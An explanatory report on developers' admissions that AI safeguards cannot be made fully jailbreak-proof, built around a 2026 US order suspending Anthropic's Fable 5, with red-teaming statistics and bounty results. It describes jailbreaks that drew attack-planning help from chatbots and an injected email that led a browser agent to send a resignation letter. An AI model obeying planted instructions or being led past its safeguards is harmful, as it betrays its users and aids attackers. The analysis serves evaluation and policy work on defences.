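# AI developers' admissions that no model is fully jailbreak-proof, and their use as evidence of risk

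## What a jailbreak is and who judges the risk

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does what its safeguards should block. Safeguards are measures that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as writing malicious software. The leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) all use them. Developers concede in print that people can get past their safeguards and that complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably unachievable.

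A government official who reads a developer's admission that no model is fully jailbreak-proof has to decide whether it is a fair warning to customers, an excuse prepared in case something goes wrong, or a ground for action, since the developer concedes that its protection is incomplete. The US government faced a version of this choice in June 2026, when its order over a reported jailbreak took offline two models made by the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

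### The vocabulary, on a harmless case

Suppose a bookseller's chatbot, built on a language model, must never give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer who gets the murderer's name by phrasing a question oddly has jailbroken the chatbot. The jailbreak is narrow if the phrasing works only for that novel, and universal if the customer can put the same few lines in front of any question and get the ending of every novel in the shop.

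Sources differ on what makes a jailbreak "universal". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the word when the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* uses it for a method that unblocks a wide range of capabilities within a single field, cybersecurity. So when a company reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, the claim may apply only to cybersecurity.

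Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the person working against the safeguards. For example, a publisher hides a line in a web page of book reviews, telling any AI system that reads the page to recommend the publisher's own titles. A customer asks a chatbot for a neutral comparison, and the chatbot reads the page and gives the customer an advertisement. Some specialists treat the two terms as synonyms, as 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* does in presenting a scoring system for jailbreaks, so a reader has to check which one a given admission is about.

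The bookseller can add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads each question and answer and blocks any that appears to involve a book's ending. The classifier will make mistakes. For example, it may block a customer's question about how to finish a loaf from a baking book, which would be a false positive. If the bookseller also trains the chatbot to refuse to reveal endings and has a clerk read the day's conversations each evening, the shop has defence in depth, meaning several imperfect safeguards arranged so that one failure does not decide the outcome.

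Before opening, the bookseller might pay a few people to try to get endings out of the chatbot. This is red-teaming, an authorised attempt to defeat the safeguards in order to find their weak points. The bookseller might then publish a document describing what the chatbot can do, what the testers tried and how often they succeeded, which corresponds to a system card. Uplift is what a model's help adds to what a person could already do with other tools. Leaking the ending of a novel that any encyclopaedia summarises gives the customer almost no uplift, but leaking the ending of an unpublished novel would give more.

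### One request through the layers

Anthropic has described the layers of safeguards around Fable 5 in some detail, so they serve as the example here. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Suppose a member of the public pastes a program into Fable 5 and asks it to find unreported security weaknesses.

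A program's maintainer needs to know its weaknesses, and an intruder would like to know them too. In a post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited use (such as building ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign use (such as debugging). A request to look for weaknesses can fall into either dual-use group. Anthropic considers it low-risk if other widely available tools could find the flaw. Otherwise, it counts the request as high-risk and wants it blocked. This test is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows which kind of flaw a program has until after the search.

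As a first safeguard, developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, so Fable 5 may refuse. But training relies on examples, which may not cover every way of framing a request. In *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, Kumari adds that a model can respond differently to similar inputs, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone repeats or modifies it.

If Fable 5 does not refuse a request, a classifier can still block it. The user then gets a notice, and the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can sometimes trick them. To compensate, the company adds a safety margin by setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this margin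 much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wider margin produces more false positives. Our user may well be the program's legitimate maintainer and may still have the request blocked. When Anthropic tightened the classifiers again at the end of June 2026, it said that the new version would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The last layer works after an attack has happened. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, study jailbreaks and shut down attacks that got through. This layer can act too late, since suspending an account does not take back an answer that the user has already copied. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, encountered such a delay when it covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror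 Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

Suppose refusal training and the classifier each let through one harmful request in ten. If their failures are independent, one request in a hundred gets past both. An attacker who tries a hundred times then has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but those attempts also give the monitoring layer many chances to detect the attack. Independence is a fragile assumption, because wording that gets past refusal training may also get past the classifier. The second layer would then add much less protection than the multiplication suggests. This is consistent with Anthropic's stated aim, which is for any jailbreak to be narrow or require a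 lot of resources to produce, with monitoring to catch the ones that work.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Public argument about jailbreaks tends to run together four claims:

1. Some way past the safeguards exists.
2. Someone has found a specific way past them.
3. That way gives an attacker real uplift.
4. Someone has used it to do harm.

Each needs its own evidence, and none of the first three implies the one after it. Developers usually admit only that some way past the safeguards exists.

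Developers' admissions that no model is fully jailbreak-proof are consistent with US government findings. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards, and cites a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, that no AI system can be made fully secure. A statement that applies to every model on the market is useful for planning, but it gives an official no reason to act against one model and not its competitors.

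Showing that someone has found a specific bypass requires producing it and, ideally, having someone else reproduce it. Even then the bypass may be trivial, because the classifier blocks some harmless answers as a safety margin. A prompt that obtains one of these answers is a jailbreak by definition, even if the developer had little objection to giving the answer. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June 2026 in or near this category. Anthropic set the margin itself, so it is an interested party, and an outsider who wants to check its judgement has to ask what the same attacker could have obtained elsewhere.

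Measuring uplift, the help a chatbot gives beyond what a person could get without it, requires a baseline. In a covert test, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots and obtained attack-planning information that GAO judged largely viable. Anthropic, whose model was among the four, objected that GAO had not measured what a person could have assembled without a chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Anthropic's objection seems correct, but it leaves the size of the uplift unknown, and it could be large. Uplift also changes even when the model doesn't, because Anthropic and others measure it against the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that is alarming in the month of release may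 add little a year later, when several unguarded models can do the same thing.

Evidence of harm has to come from events outside the laboratory. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. This is evidence of malicious use, but it doesn't establish how much damage the jailbreaks themselves added. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises grading an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and giving much less weight to the jailbreak technique alone.

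People on both sides of the argument skip steps. A critic who concludes that a model is dangerous because its developer admits safeguards can fail has not shown that anyone found a bypass or measured the uplift from it. A company that answers a specific report with "all models can be jailbroken" is making a claim nobody disputed. Anthropic gave a better answer in its statement of 12 June 2026. It acknowledged that bypasses exist, described the one at issue as potential and narrow, and argued separately that the reported findings gave no uplift specific to Mythos and that nobody had shown Anthropic a harmful result. Those last two claims are factual, and someone other than Anthropic has to judge them.

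### The official bodies

Six official bodies have some part in that judging. Three of them can force a company to do something.

- The US Commerce Department controls exports and can compel: according to CNAS, its June 2026 directive was the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within NIST and so within Commerce, evaluates models under voluntary agreements and cannot compel.
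- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's science and technology department and cannot compel.
- GAO audits and investigates for Congress and cannot order a company to change a product.
- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and can demand documents from companies and bring cases against them.
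- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can demand information from their providers and fine them.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026, but most of the documents about the June order use the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center's work in terms of voluntary agreements and standards. AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions.

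GAO's role is the most unusual. Its *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities* (2007) explains that GAO's covert tests traditionally looked for weaknesses at executive branch agencies. Such reviews normally end in recommendations to the agency concerned, but GAO tested private chatbots and made no recommendations.

Much of the technical knowledge is therefore held by offices that have no power to act on it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, and describes it as peripheral to the Fable 5 decision, even though its parent department formally made that decision. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that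 CAISI has no permanent leader.

AISI has more money and, according to Transformer, more influence within its own government, but it too depends on what companies agree to show it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, which Anthropic could have refused.

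Government testers' findings may also go unpublished. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the changes of June 2026 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This account may well be accurate, but Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, so the public has CAISI's verdict only from Anthropic. The White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the framework was voluntary and that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics.

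## What developers have said about the limits of their safeguards, and why

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published statements about the limits of their safeguards since May 2025. The exact wording matters because most of what outsiders know about a model's weak points comes from the company that sells it. Admitting that somebody will now and then get one forbidden answer concedes much less than admitting that somebody will eventually bypass the safeguards on a whole field. Several of the statements concern prompt injection, so they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than they appear.

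### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic put its position in print three times in June 2026, and the wording changed each time.

In the post that launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic wrote that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". A footnote defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (software that steers a model through a task) that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were absent. The statement appears in the passage on cybersecurity classifiers, just after the report that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

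The US directive arrived three days later, and Anthropic responded the same day. The company wrote that perfect jailbreak resistance is "not currently possible for any model provider", that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that people will probably find universal ones in time. It added, "We stated this clearly when we released Fable 5."

That is mostly fair. The launch post had plainly acknowledged the worse kind of jailbreak. But its section on safeguards did not claim that rival companies' safeguards had the same weakness, and it mentioned narrow jailbreaks only in the footnote. Anthropic's objection to the order relied mainly on the claim about the whole industry, which was much more prominent on 12 June than at launch.

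By 30 June the government had lifted the controls. In the post announcing the model's return, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks, dropping the word "currently" from its earlier wording. It also gave a milder forecast than before, predicting many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. On universal jailbreaks, Anthropic said only that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5 and that researchers were still trying. It did not repeat its statement from 18 days earlier that universal jailbreaks would likely be discovered eventually. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but readers need all three texts to understand Anthropic's full position.

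### OpenAI, from the Atlas browser to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's most quoted concession is about prompt injection. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which the model views pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams and social engineering on the web. It illustrated the danger with an attack that its automated attacker had discovered. A malicious email sits in a user's inbox, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent sends the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI used the example to train a more resistant version of the agent. It also conceded that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", meaning that the company can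 lower the odds that an agent obeys a planted instruction but has trouble promising that this will never happen.

The clearest statements about jailbreaks specifically are in OpenAI's system cards. In the card for GPT-5.6, dated 9 July 2026, OpenAI wrote of universal jailbreaks that it is "likely that some such jailbreaks will exist for any model", and called jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaced "any model" with "any deep learning based model". Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the technique behind today's frontier models. The new wording ties the weakness to that technique and leaves open whether a system built in some other way could avoid it. OpenAI did not explain the change and may not have meant much by it.

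On the day the Astra card came out, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor. This short document, which most people would read first, does not say that jailbreaks will still exist. That admission is in the tenth section of the full card.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, has the same gap, even though OpenAI promised there to "be transparent about what risks remain". It comes closest to filling the gap by reporting that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, which lets readers work out that it failed to refuse about one in twelve.

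OpenAI was willing to include bad news in the overview, where it disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It may have left out the jailbreak admission because that applies to every model and was no longer news. A customer deciding whether to rely on Astra would still want to know it.

### Google, and the companies that others speak for

Google published its statements earlier, and they concern prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced Gemini 2.5 as the company's "most secure model family to date". IT Brief New Zealand quotes the same research team as cautioning that "no model is completely immune" and that determined attackers might still find new vulnerabilities. In June 2025 Google described a layered defence for Gemini, meant to make attacks harder. Gavish (2026) wrote for the company's security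 team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

An official can learn little from these sentences about whether a malicious user could get Gemini's help with a cyberattack, because different safeguards apply in that case and may be stronger or weaker.

Anthropic's phrase "any model provider" also covers Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but Anthropic's opinion of its competitors' safeguards is not an admission by those competitors.

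### What the wording commits a company to

The table sets out the main statements in order of date.

| Date | Company | What it concedes | Whose models | Claim of strength alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google DeepMind | No complete immunity to prompt injection | Any model | Its most secure model family |
| 22 December 2025 | OpenAI | Prompt injection unlikely ever to be solved | Browser agents | Risk can keep falling |
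| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks not completely preventable | Not specified | Most robust of the models an outside partner tested |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic | Narrow jailbreaks now, universal ones probably later | Every provider's | More effective safeguards than any earlier model's |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | Full robustness probably impossible | Any AI model | The strongest safeguards it has applied |
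| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | Some universal jailbreaks likely to exist | Any model | Its most comprehensive set of safeguards |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | Some universal jailbreaks likely to exist | Any deep learning model | Its most robust frontier model |

If perfect resistance is impossible only for now, an official can reasonably ask when it will become possible and whether a dangerous model should wait until then. If it is impossible for good, waiting for it amounts to a permanent ban, and the official has to decide how much risk is acceptable after all safeguards are in place. Anthropic's wording of 12 June ("not currently") allows the first response, and its wording of 30 June ("ever") points to the second. The companies all hedge, using "suspect", "likely" and "probably", and they offer these statements as expert judgement without proof.

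The best-known admissions are about models in general, but the same documents contain specific statements about the companies' own models. These are much more informative, because a company knows its own safeguards far better than anyone else's. At launch, Anthropic reported that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing so far, often within hours, and expected to find more like them.

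OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.6 card that it worries less about narrow jailbreaks than universal ones because serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model's work gets worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially.

The argument holds only if a failed bypass sends the attacker back to the start, a condition OpenAI leaves implicit. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges, each needs a bypass, and a bypass works nine times in ten. If the attacker can retry each failed step, the attack takes about 56 requests on average (50 ÷ 0.9), and that number grows in proportion to the attack's length. If every failure forces a restart, for instance because the company closes the account and the work is lost, the average rises to about 1,930 requests and grows exponentially with length. A company that dismisses narrow jailbreaks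 for this reason is therefore relying heavily on its monitoring.

In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi thinks that OpenAI's reasoning also explains why the June bypass of Fable 5 was probably not a practical problem. He adds that defensive and offensive security work overlap, so a user who asks for one gets much of the other. By September, OpenAI had refined its position. In the Astra card, it still gave priority to reusable attacks, but it also considered any narrow failure that enables an important step towards severe harm. It also warned that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into something harmful.

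**Claims of relative strength.** Each admission in the table comes with some reassurance, usually that the new safeguards are better than the old ones. Even if that is true, readers can learn little from it about the remaining risk, because the most robust model on the market might resist a skilled attacker for a year or only for an afternoon. Anthropic made a more useful claim on 12 June, when it wrote that its layered defences bring Fable 5's risks down to a level comparable with models already deployed across the industry. An outsider could test that, at least in principle, by giving the same attackers the same amount of time with Fable 5 and with its competitors.

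### Reasons the companies give

The main reason Anthropic gives for discussing the limit is that its whole approach is based on that limit. The company wrote on 12 June that it chose defence in depth because perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible today.

The same premise justifies a burden on customers, whose data Anthropic keeps for 30 days. The rule also covers Mythos 5, future models of similar capability, and traffic that reaches the models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic acknowledged that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". In the launch post, it had promised not to train models on the data, to log all human access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. If the classifiers caught everything, Anthropic would have a much weaker case for keeping business customers' conversations, though it also wants the records to reduce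 false positives.

OpenAI called jailbreaks endemic, then used that point to explain why it gives trusted testers more access than an attacker would have, including access to the reasoning of the system that monitors the model. Anthropic invited outside researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks through a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It wrote that it wants itself and its safety partners to find the major jailbreaks before malicious actors do. Admitting that jailbreaks are possible helps a company ask for these reports, since it would have trouble explaining the request if it claimed its model was unbreakable.

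Developers also say they disclose limits to inform users, and OpenAI's Atlas post is the best example. OpenAI said that it shared the resignation-letter demonstration to help users and researchers understand such attacks, and that being "clear-eyed" about the tradeoff between an agent's power and its exposure is part of building responsibly. It also advised users to leave the agent logged out of accounts where possible, check its confirmation requests, and give it narrow instructions. Such advice is more useful than a general statement that all models have flaws, because it tells users how to limit the damage.

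Anthropic also used its admission to argue against a standard of perfection. The argument of 12 June runs roughly as follows:

1. Every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.
2. The government has recalled a model because of a potential narrow jailbreak.
3. If the government applied that standard to everyone, it would essentially halt all new frontier deployments.

This argument works against a rule under which any narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, but not against one that also considers what the model can do once its safeguards fail. An official could accept that no model is fully jailbreak-proof and still treat Fable 5 differently, on the ground that the underlying model can do more damage once someone gets through. Anthropic therefore needed its separate claim that the reported technique had exposed no such capability, which the admission does not support.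 In the same statement, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

### Reasons that outsiders can only infer

A company that expects people to break its model has an interest in saying so first. SecurityWeek reported that, shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around the model's restrictions. Within three days of publishing its launch-day admission, Anthropic was pointing back to it. The admission was useful, but that does not show Anthropic wrote it for that purpose. The company also had reason to believe it, because about a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a public challenge to an earlier Anthropic defence had ended after five days with a universal jailbreak.

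Legal caution is another plausible motive. A company that called its safeguards impenetrable could be accused of deception after the first serious break, whereas one that had published a warning could point to it. Some developers also have duties to disclose risks. Neither reason appears in Anthropic's posts of 12 and 30 June or in OpenAI's Atlas post, but the posts would probably omit both whether or not lawyers were involved. OpenAI does describe an internal procedure. The safeguards section of each of its two system cards summarizes a longer report, which informed the company's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Part of what OpenAI publishes therefore follows from its own framework, though it withholds some details because they could help attackers.

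The timing of Anthropic's admissions helps an outsider somewhat in judging its motives. On 9 June, the company had no recall to contest, and the admission could easily have put customers off. On 12 June, much the same admission supported its case against a government order. The earlier text is therefore better evidence of candour. Motive matters less to whether the statement is true, and on that point NIST's finding about AI systems in general is consistent with what the companies say.

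### Do the admissions excuse failure?

Critics of the Atlas post objected more to its comparison of prompt injection with scams than to the admission itself. The Decoder argued that people can learn to recognise social engineering, while a technical fix for prompt injection is up to OpenAI. On this reading, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because humans do.

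The first half of the criticism is partly right. Users cannot retrain the model or inspect its reasoning, so advice to them can only supplement the developer's safeguards. OpenAI did not present its advice as more than that. Most of the post describes the company's own work: an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses, new training against what it finds, and changes to the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that narrower instructions do not eliminate the risk.

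An attack that works on one copy of an agent may work on many others, whereas a person who falls for a scam makes one mistake. The web's survival despite human gullibility is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand the same failure in agents. The Decoder concluded that it is hard to justify using agents for sensitive tasks such as banking until someone solves prompt injection. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, likewise reported that OpenAI's admission raised questions about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web, with experts calling the risks "a feature not a bug". OpenAI wants users to trust an agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague. Even such a colleague sometimes opens the wrong attachment, and employers normally limit what one person can do unchecked. The admission alone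 therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about which tasks to give agents while the flaw persists.

A developer's admission can also be recorded as a risk. *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the matter as an "AI hazard", meaning a circumstance in which the use of AI could plausibly lead to harm. The explanation is labelled as AI-generated, so it should not count as the OECD's considered judgement. The classification is defensible, because OpenAI had demonstrated a working attack. Still, the entry rests on press coverage of what a company chose to disclose. A competitor that had the same flaw but published no blog post about it might not appear at all, so comparing companies by counting such entries would penalise disclosure.

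### Do the warnings advertise the product?

The other common charge is that the warnings of danger surrounding the admissions sound like praise of the product. Anthropic had told the public that Mythos-class models were so capable at hacking that it could not release them widely without new safeguards. The Decoder found it ironic that, after months of loud warnings that stressed how superior the model was, Anthropic had to argue in the June dispute that models already on the market could do similar things. Anthropic also had money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, making it Anthropic's most expensive release.

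Anthropic's two claims are compatible. On 30 June it said that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and that the reported technique had reached only capabilities that weaker models share. Both can be true because a jailbreak may unlock only some of what a model can do. Whether that happened here depends on tests of the model and the technique, not on the company's motives.

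Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic meant the warnings. It kept the first Mythos model from the general public, accepted more false positives, and imposed a retention policy that its customers disliked, all of which costs money. This evidence is not conclusive, since holding back a product can also make people want it more, but a company interested only in publicity could have issued the warnings without most of these costs.

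The standard for release is a more serious difficulty. When Anthropic first restricted its Mythos-class model in April, it said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse". On 9 June, it declared the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and said in the same post that universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent completely. The two statements are consistent if "reliably" means less than "completely". But Anthropic decided how much less, and the launch post does not give a failure rate or a level of attacker effort at which the company would have held the model back. Axios noted that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. Axios's launch report describes the new guardrails and how they were tested, but does not mention that Anthropic expected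 them to be imperfect. Anthropic had published that limit on launch day, but readers who relied on the Axios report would have learned of it three days later, from the dispute over the order.

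## How safety reports measure resistance to jailbreaks

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This estimate is more useful than an admission that no model is fully jailbreak-proof, because a test could prove it wrong. Anthropic did not include it in the launch post.

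Developers publish several figures relevant to jailbreak resistance: attack success rates, hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, bounty results, false-positive rates, and comparisons with earlier models. These figures mean little unless the reader knows who attacked the model, what access they had, how long they spent, and what counted as success.

### Attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden output. Anthropic's main attack success rate for Fable 5 is 5%, measured on short hacking tasks. The company told a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards to make Fable 5 complete the tasks. This automated attacker had up to 400 turns per run and could rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. The same attacker succeeded on 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their ordinary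 safeguards.

The 5% is a share of tasks, so it depends on which tasks were chosen and can't be converted into the chance that a single prompt gets through. In the launch post, Anthropic described most of the tasks as simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and wrote that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. A model can fail a hard task because it lacks the skill, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. Anthropic tried to rule this out by designing its red-teaming tasks so that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them.

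An unnamed outside partner reported an even better result, with Fable 5 complying with 0% of the partner's harmful single-message requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreaks. Yet AISI's red-teamers, working on the same launch version of the safeguards, got answers to single-message offensive requests within a few hours. Both results can be right because the partner used public techniques, which Anthropic could also look up, while AISI developed its own. A 0% compliance rate against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model resists new ones.

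In the jailbreak section of its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI instead tests the model without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so the scores cover refusal training alone. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had reported that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% of the same requests.

That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over the earlier models. The card describes a fixed set of prompts from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak those earlier models, and OpenAI concedes that they are therefore expected to score low. If the 91.5% comes from this set or a similar one, part of the gap exists because the prompts were developed against the earlier models. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of Astra's training, which guards against the possibility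 that Astra had only learned to resist the attacker it trained with.

OpenAI's figures on prompt injection suggest how much the choice of attacker matters. On the company's own automated attacks, which come from the same programme that it uses to train the model, Astra's failure rate was 0.21% per query, down from 3.77% for its predecessor. That is an eighteenfold improvement. Gray Swan, an outside security company, ran 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, which is about threefold. The difference in counting explains little of this: if attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a factor of 3.5. (It is a coincidence that Astra also failed to refuse 8.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak requests.)

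Developers also change their tests, which makes results harder to compare over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor it released on 1 September, reports results from a revised version of the automated attack. Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven, and upgraded the model that checks for cheating. It rightly reran the new test on older models too, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The September results are not directly comparable with June's 5%, which came from the earlier version of the test.

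### Hours without a universal jailbreak

At launch, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty, a competition that pays people to break the safeguards, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The testing time was the most prominent figure the company gave.

According to the system card, the 1,000 hours come from a public competition against Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5 as most readers would assume. Anthropic had fitted Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe (a detector that reads the model's internal activity). Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts, which it believed corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours", or about 36 seconds per attempt. Vetted participants attacked Fable 5 itself in a private competition, but made only 2,000 submissions, which would amount to 20 hours if each took as long as a public attempt.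 The "thousands of hours" that Anthropic has claimed is a separate total for all its testers together, not for the bounty alone.

The table sets the bounty beside the contracted tests for which Anthropic reported some measure of effort.

| Test | Target | Effort | Universal jailbreaks | Narrower breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, to 5 June 2026 | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | None | 2, on simpler tasks |
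| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None | None |
| 10a Labs, for the June card | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None | None |
| Trajectory Labs, for the June card | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one approach, about five on another | None | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, for the September card | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | None | 11 candidates |
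| 10a Labs, for the September card | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | None | None |

What does a clean record of 1,000 hours establish? Suppose that the hours are comparable and independent, so that each has the same small chance *r* of producing a universal jailbreak, whatever happens in the others. The probability of finding none in 1,000 hours is then about e^(−1,000*r*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the value at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

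e^(−1,000*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 3/1,000 per hour

That is one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. A clean record is therefore strong evidence that a safeguard breaks less often than once every 100 hours, but not that it breaks less often than once every 400 hours, which is how long ten people working full time put in over a week. The same calculation gives one per 25 hours for the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1.

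In early 2025 Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers study, which introduced the approach it later followed for Fable 5's classifiers. The company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, uses a language model to generate examples from it, and trains classifiers on those examples. Bounty participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none of them found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all ten forbidden questions. That put the upper bound on the rate of such jailbreaks at one per 1,000 hours. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public, in the challenge that ended with a universal jailbreak after five days and roughly 3,700 more hours of attempts. At the upper bound, one would expect three or four such jailbreaks in that many hours, so the break was compatible with the earlier result, even without allowing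 for differences between the two versions.

Real hours are neither comparable nor independent, and most of the departures make the safeguards look stronger than they are:

- **Access.** Bounty participants could not reach the model through its programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both as limits on its confidence. An attacker without these handicaps would find jailbreaks faster.
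- **Skill.** An hour of quick attempts by a hobbyist counts the same as an hour of a specialist's work. The rate for specialists could be above even the upper bound.
- **Overlap.** Many participants probably try the same familiar techniques. A thousand hours of overlapping effort then carry the information of far fewer independent ones, and the honest bound is looser than 333 hours.
- **Learning.** Attackers build on what they and others have already tried, so the discovery rate may rise with time. A quiet first thousand hours would then tell us less about the next thousand.

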